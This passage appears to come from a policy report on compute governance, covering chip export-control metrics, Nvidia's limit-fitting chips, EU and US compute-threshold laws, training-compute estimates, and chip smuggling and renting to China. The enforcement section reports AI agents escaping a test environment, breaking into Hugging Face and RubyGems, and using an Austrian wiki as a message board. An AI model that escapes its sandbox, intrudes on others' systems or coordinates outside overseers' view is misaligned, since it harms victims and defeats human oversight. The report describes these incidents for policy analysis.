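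The constant changes also wasted inspectors' time. After one of Sun Microsystems' distributors sold a computer to a Chinese military institute without a licence, and Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress required officials to check every exported machine above 2,000 MTOPS in countries such as China. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. A year earlier, President Clinton had said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required it.

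### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which Wassenaar's members had accepted the year before. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulations need:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The weights reflect how close each type came to its peak speed on real problems.

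The formula mostly excludes clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through two systems built from the same AMD processor. One processor core does 0.0052 trillion operations a second and scores 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 of these cores scores 6.39, because Cray's special network joins them. If the same 4,096 cores are split among 1,024 four-core servers connected by ordinary Ethernet, the official score is 0.00624, the score of one server, even though the system's raw arithmetic speed is the same as the Cray's.

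This made the rule practical again. Exporters could calculate a score from published data, and officials could concentrate on a few expensive machines sold to order. To achieve this, officials stopped trying to control the cheap clusters that had undermined the previous limit.

APP also gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it is. This gap hardly mattered in 2006, but developers later found that AI models train well on 16-bit numbers. A chip built only for 16-bit arithmetic would have scored zero under APP, though the old CTP formula would have counted it.

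### The current measure for AI chips

American rules now rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by bit length. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

The H100's figure is for 16-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers it does about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The two results are almost equal because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed. This removes the weak point of CTP, because a maker no longer gains by quoting its chip's speed on shorter or longer numbers.

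Since October 2023 the American rules have also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. Without this second test, a maker could get under a TPP limit of 4,800 by splitting the design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,956, and selling a customer four times as many. Each smaller chip would still have a density of 19.4.

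Regulators can also add up TPP to measure whole data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing, equal to about 758 H100s. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), separate sites count together if they are connected to work as a single pool. The officials who wrote APP had chosen not to add up ordinary networks, but their successors decided it was necessary.

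### How Nvidia fitted its chips to the limits

The first AI chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and had connections to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, the A100, just met both thresholds. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast but had slower connections. It later did the same with the H100 and called the result the H800.

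| Chip | TPP | Connection, GB per second | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

The H800 had more than three times the TPP threshold in the rule, but a drafting flaw made it legal. The rule restricted only chips that reached both the TPP and connection-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by staying below one of them. It reduced the connection speed, which mattered less. Slower connections make training harder, but engineers can program around them. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

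The October 2023 rule dropped the connection test. It covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower band covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. Nvidia responded with the H20, a full-sized chip that does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H100's rate and fell just below both thresholds of the lower band. China had taken much the same approach to the 300 km range limit with its M-11 missile.

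The second rule restricted Chinese buyers far more than the first. They needed nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. But TPP does not measure memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. When a finished model writes text, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was good for running AI models, though poor for training them. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well.

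A company that designs chips to just meet a legal limit is obeying the law, and the limit works if the chips it permits are bad enough at the forbidden purpose. The 2022 rule did little to achieve this, but the 2023 rule made the permitted chips considerably worse for training. The government took a year to correct the mistake in the 2022 rule, and Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought in the meantime.

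### Capping all processors or only AI chips

Export rules restrict where a chip may go, but some people want to forbid companies from making chips above a certain speed at all. Anthony Berglas's early proposal to reduce the power of new processors would have covered the central processing units (CPUs) that run every laptop, phone and hospital record system. A cap on only highly parallel chips would not affect those CPUs.

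The one advantage of a general cap is that nobody has to decide what an AI chip is. Otherwise it achieves very little for the disruption it causes. Suppose a typical desktop CPU has 16 cores running at 5 billion cycles a second, and each core completes 32 operations on 32-bit numbers per cycle. That is 2.56 trillion operations a second and a TPP of 82. One H100 has the same TPP as 193 of these CPUs. To seriously hinder AI training on CPUs, the limit would have to be far below the performance of computers people already own, and it would slow down all their other work too.

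CPUs are good at long chains of different instructions, each depending on the last, while AI chips apply the same instruction to thousands of numbers at once. Few jobs outside AI need this on a large scale, and the main ones are graphics, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Supporters of the narrower cap therefore expect much less opposition from the rest of the economy. They also point out that regulators would deal with only a handful of designers and factories.

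A performance limit meant for AI chips can also cover gaming cards, because AI chips are descended from the processors that draw video games and both do the same sort of arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285. That is higher than the A100, which had been the company's best data-centre chip two years earlier. The October 2023 rule therefore covered the 4090, and Nvidia brought out a slightly slower version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

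The 4090 D has a density of about 7.7, well above the threshold of 5.92. It was exempt because the density test does not apply to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Officials had to rely on a chip's intended use, but a buyer can put a thousand unmodified gaming cards in a warehouse and use them as a data centre.

Defenders of the narrower cap reply that the two kinds of chip differ in ways that matter for large training runs. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, its memory is about a third as fast, and it lacks the high-speed links that connect data-centre chips. A large model has to be split among many such cards, which spend much of their time exchanging data. A cap could set separate limits on memory and links, and restrict a chip that exceeded any of them. This would avoid the mistake of 2022. Gamers would barely notice a limit on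 links, though they would notice one on memory sooner.

That defence works for now. Critics expect makers to design the best possible AI chip just below any limit, and regulators to respond by widening the law until it covers home computers. Some supporters of a cap accept part of this criticism. They would leave consumer chips alone unless production grew enough to matter, and then either limit the number sold or make companies redesign them to train AI badly. Nvidia tried something like the second idea on a small scale in 2021, when it altered some gaming cards to halve their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to keep them for gamers. The company accidentally released software that removed the restriction on one card within weeks, and by May 2022 miners had a program that removed it from nearly all of them. AI training would be harder to block, because mining Ethereum is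 one fixed calculation, while training consists of general matrix arithmetic that games increasingly use too.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids some of these difficulties by limiting how much computing power anyone may keep in one place. The limit is 16 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 253,000, equal to 48 RTX 4090s. No gamer owns that many, though a film studio or a university laboratory might. But if gaming cards doubled in speed every two and a half years, a single card would reach the limit about 14 years after the RTX 4090 appeared, and the treaty is supposed to last for decades. Export officials could raise their threshold as chips improved, because they only wanted to keep other countries some years behind. The treaty's limit would have to stay where it is, because a training run that the treaty treats as dangerous stays dangerous however common the hardware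 becomes. Governments would then have to restrict gaming chips as well, or start registering home computers.

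## Enforcing national laws on AI developers

Laws on AI developers use compute thresholds, which trigger extra duties but leave companies free to train models of any size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", so its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect its weights from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if it judges the model just as capable.

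California's law, SB 53, has a threshold ten times higher and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety plan and normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own thresholds, and New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law.

| Law | Threshold | In force | Maximum penalty |
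|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The United States has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 order made companies report plans for training runs above 10^26 FLOP and told cloud companies to identify their customers (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*), but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

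### Estimating a model's training compute

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, to train. That is 3.6 times the European threshold but 36 percent of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was about this size, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Ten thousand H100s would need about 6 weeks at full speed, or about 15 weeks at a more realistic 40 percent.

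The formula works only with the right parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller count, well under the European threshold, and 6 × 10^25 with the larger one, well over it. DeepSeek published both parameter counts, but many companies publish neither.

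Training also continues after the model has processed its training text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. To reach California's threshold, the example model would have to generate and be trained on 20 trillion tokens of its own attempts. The European and Californian laws both count this stage, but an outsider cannot see how long it lasted.

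Other methods raise the question of whose computation counts:

- **Synthetic data** is training text that another model wrote. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. The AI Act's preamble says to include this work, while California's definition does not mention it. A developer that buys the text may not know which model produced it.
- **Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a large one. A 30-billion-parameter student trained on 5 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of what its teacher used, yet it may pick up many of the teacher's abilities. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million.
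- **Merging** averages the parameters of two models, which takes almost no computation. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, neither crosses the European threshold but their sum does. If both started from the same base model, however, adding them counts the base twice.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 120 times what the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow for further training.

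These uncertainties matter little for a reporting law, because the largest developers are far over the threshold by any method of counting. The Commission can also designate a model that is unusually capable for its FLOP count. The uncertainties would matter more for a compute cap, because every developer near the limit would have a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest count.

### Who finds out, and what they can demand

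Regulators usually learn from the developer that a model has crossed a computing threshold. The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold, or once they know that it will. They often know before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips and decide how long to run them. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using, but not necessarily what for.

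An open letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies give notice before a large run, and that data centres later supply usage reports and admit auditors. Under this proposal, which goes further than any American or European law, a company that refused would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

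The Commission has strong powers over a developer it already knows about. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

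California relies more on its attorney general, who can sue, and on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report a serious danger. California's fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties, compared with 3 percent in Europe.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The first real test came when AI models attacked other organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases of its models entering other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

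The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. By the end of the month, its AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 developers, mostly ones it had no informal contact with. In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

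It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers think this exemption applies to them. A Commission official disagreed, saying the law can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. A compute cap could not include such an exemption, because the training run itself would be the offence.

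Self-reporting has been patchy. OpenAI filed a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a Commission spokesman confirmed that it filed no formal report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a library of software packages (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but does not define the threshold precisely. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no fine.

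American states have moved faster, mostly with older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Neither claim depends on the size of a training run. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders oversee it (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Four nonprofit groups have also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business to halt dangerous development (Public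 Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

No regulator has publicly disputed a developer's FLOP count, so nobody knows how well the thresholds would work against a company that lied. An undeclared training run would be harder to notice than the summer's attacks, because it would leave no outside victim with records to check. Hugging Face, a victim of those attacks, reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders from its own systems.

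### Would developers move abroad?

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks strict national rules would drive AI developers out. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) contrasts them with banks, which cannot escape supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source", meaning move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its models.

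A company cannot avoid the EU's AI Act by moving abroad, because the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco but still have to answer questions from EU regulators. They would have to give up their European customers to avoid the Act. Some companies do withhold products from the EU instead of moving. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Meta's dispute was mainly about data rules.

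Large training runs also tie a company to particular places. Ten thousand H100s would have cost about $310 million in 2025, excluding the building and power supply, and today's largest projects use far more chips. A company can rent or build a data centre in another country without moving its headquarters, but the new site needs electricity, a government willing to host it and chips, which the United States can restrict through export licences. The company would also have to persuade its researchers to move, and its owners and cloud partners would mostly remain subject to American law.

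Koonin thinks a determined developer needs only a bank card and a cloud account, and that nobody could tell training a 70-billion-parameter model from running a weather forecast. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below all the thresholds in the table. This example is a serious problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. But the present laws target much larger runs, and Belfield expects only five to ten companies to matter for those.

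No leading developer appears to have moved to avoid a compute threshold. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, the first year of SB 53, which was most of the American total. This is weak evidence that such laws don't drive developers away, because half the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already there, and the law requires little of them. A company that can comply by publishing a safety plan has no reason to leave, but a ban on its next model would give it a strong one.

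Publishing a model's weights is the most effective of Koonin's three escapes. If a model above the threshold is openly published, the AI Act still holds its developer responsible, but officials cannot retrieve the copies.

### Legal challenges in the United States

The immediate threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up a task force the following month. In November 2026 the department announced a larger "Super Intelligence Task Force" to take over the first one's work, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department does not appear to have sued over a state compute threshold yet.

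An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The effect on enforcement would depend on whether the federal duties were as strong as the state duties they replaced.

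Companies could also bring constitutional challenges. They might argue that California is regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a Californian ban on pork from cramped pens even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Free speech is a more promising argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could object to a compulsory safety plan on similar grounds. The state would have a better case for demanding plain facts, such as a FLOP count or an account of a break-in.

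Inspections raise a different problem because a company's computers hold trade secrets and customer data. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand to help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break in before the court could decide what a company must do. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for guest records before being penalized for refusing. The Court allows inspections without that step only in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearms sales, and AI development is not yet one of them.

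None of these objections clearly rules out a compute threshold, but a national cap would need much firmer legal authority. The federal order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and bars officials from treating it as permission for mandatory licensing, so a cap would almost certainly require an act of Congress. If the government also confiscated chips, their owners could demand compensation.

### Why nuclear licensing was easier to begin

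The United States could license nuclear power with little resistance because there was no private nuclear industry to oppose it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. Congress let companies build reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964, so they entered an industry that already had a regulator.

AI, by contrast, has been developed mainly by companies. Bernabei and colleagues cite a count in which companies led the development of 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning systems of 2022. Governments are now imposing duties on companies that already own the chips, employ the experts and have millions of customers who would object if a service disappeared.

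A regulator can easily keep track of the companies involved in AI because there are so few. American regulators license more than 90 power reactors, whereas only a handful of developers carry out the largest AI training runs. Belfield also points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The bigger difficulty is that each of these companies is rich enough to fight a rule for years, and the government wants the industry to grow.

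## AI chip export controls since 2022: smuggling, rented computing power and licences

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. No government had tried to enforce a limit on computing power on this scale before, and China's technology companies are far richer than the agents who bought centrifuge parts for Pakistan. Restricted computing power has reached these companies, or could have, in three ways, of which only smuggling plainly broke the law. Smugglers brought chips into China, data centres in other countries rented out time on their chips, and American officials licensed some sales.

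### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department announced its first AI chip rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some equipment for making chips, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that licenses exports.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip covered by the rule stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server.

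A second rule, in October 2023, stopped sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first. To stop Chinese buyers from ordering through other countries, it also required a licence for exports to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS also added 13 companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers to whom exporters can sell only with a licence that officials usually refuse.

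President Biden's government went much further in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world. A group of close allies could buy freely, while countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Each country in between, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates to about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models.

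Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month President Trump's government announced that it would not enforce the rule. There is therefore no record of how well it would have worked, although it was the closest any government has come to rationing computing power worldwide.

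US policy on chip sales to China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of Nvidia's slow H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. China responded by restricting H20 imports. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far better than the H20 and does arithmetic as fast as the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into law in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Under the rule, a chipmaker may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. It may not divert factory capacity from US orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

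The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies and adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, through which BIS thinks chips are reaching China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

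### How many chips smugglers brought in

Smuggling seems to have become a large business only after the October 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the H800 legally. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. His industry sources told him that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight networks in mid-2024, and each network had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

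The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of chips that has the computing power of one H100. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the flow separately at each of those two points.

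For the export end, Epoch listed twelve cases from indictments, a plea deal and news reports, with a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Servers made by the American company Supermicro account for 141,000 of these, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed for 111,000. Nearly nine-tenths of the total therefore comes from two cases that no court had decided when Epoch published. Epoch adjusted the total in both directions, for allegations that may be wrong and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

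smuggled = alleged × share that really reached China / share detected

Epoch assumed that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The middle values of these ranges give about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumed that the reports were about 80 percent accurate and that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, which gives roughly 190,000 × 0.8 / 0.25, or about 610,000. It then ran the calculation many times with random values from each range and got a median of 530,000.

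The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch based the rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a range of 10 to 80 percent. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent.

For the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, which it assumed was between 38 and 150, by the 204 to 12,000 chips it assumed each sold that year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives some 118,000 chips in all. Epoch then added about a fifth for buyers who bypass the dealers. With a similar calculation for 2025, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch blended the two results.

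Other estimates overlap with Epoch's but are not independent of it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch took its dealer method from them, and the newsletter ChinaTalk used their 2024 figure to build its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald and Fist themselves had limited data. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, and called the data patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS, 2025).

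Trade statistics are a better check because they come from a separate source. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference consists of servers with the same mix of chips as the alleged Supermicro shipments, they would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this one route could account for a large part of the low estimate. Two countries' customs figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but seldom by a factor of six.

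### The alleged $2.5 billion server scheme

American prosecutors have charged several people connected with Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, over the largest smuggling scheme alleged so far. They say the defendants sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a company called Company-1 in the indictment, which passed many of them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building data centres in Thailand.

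The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. In the passages Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors explicitly state only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025. But they also say that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many servers and that brokers diverted most of them to China, so Epoch reasonably assumes that at least half arrived.

The conspirators allegedly shipped the real servers to China, then used a hair dryer to peel off the serial-number stickers and put them on dummy servers for compliance officers to inspect. Allen describes other smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China when they knew an inspection was coming. An inspector who checks only labels can't detect either trick, so some researchers want location verification built into chips.

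American officials think Nvidia should have been suspicious much earlier. They say OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space for the servers it bought, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow are "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and nobody has accused it of helping smugglers. But the servers' power needs were public knowledge and relabelling the servers could not hide them, so an exporter or official who compared those needs with the country's data-centre capacity could have stopped the shipments.

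Much of the trade consists of smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million for the chips, or about $30,000 each. Dealers usually charge more. In two of Epoch's cases, the chips sold in China for 28 percent and 106 percent above the maker's price.

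Smuggled chips still gave Chinese companies more computing power for their money than the chips they could buy legally. According to Epoch, Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 restriction and got the arithmetic capacity of about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 for the capacity of one H100, which cost about $31,000 elsewhere. A company that wanted to train models could therefore pay a smuggler twice the normal price for an H100 and still save money, although the H20 was better value for running finished models.

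### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. A Malaysian or Singaporean company bought the chips, which was legal because the buyer was not Chinese, and installed them in a local data centre. The Chinese company sent its code and data over the internet and downloaded the trained weights.

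American export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that selling computing capacity did not count as any of these. The October 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting computing capacity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of America's best AI chips. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres in a letter to the commerce secretary.

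Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Access to 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five of its 72-chip server racks, exceeds that limit.

The limit still allows a fair amount of training. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in a little under four months. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take them more than ten years. The limit would therefore stop Chinese companies from renting enough computing power to train the largest models, but not from training a model near the state of the art in 2025.

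The rule also requires an exporter to find out how a foreign data centre screens its clients and whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. The rule still applies after delivery, so a Malaysian operator that switches to Chinese clients needs a licence even though no hardware has moved. Renting through a middleman does not avoid the rule, because it covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese one, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.

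The rule still has gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media site. A supplier must tell BIS when it relies on this exemption, but checking what a customer does with its chips is much harder than counting them.

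BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule, and WilmerHale's lawyers think its authority is unclear. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now says the 2023 rule already applied wherever a Chinese company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it tells violators to report themselves. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a strong argument in court.

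Data centres that already serve Chinese clients on a large scale have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule has had little time to take effect. Its success will depend largely on the host countries. Those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other measures under the rule, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

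Renting is the easiest of the three routes for the United States to close. A cloud company can cut off a foreign client within hours, although the client keeps any model it has already trained. A smuggled chip keeps working in China for years, whatever officials decide later.

### Licences for 880,000 chips

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that Commerce normally keeps confidential. They show that between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868, about 26 percent. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies backed by the Chinese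 military, which some of them dispute.

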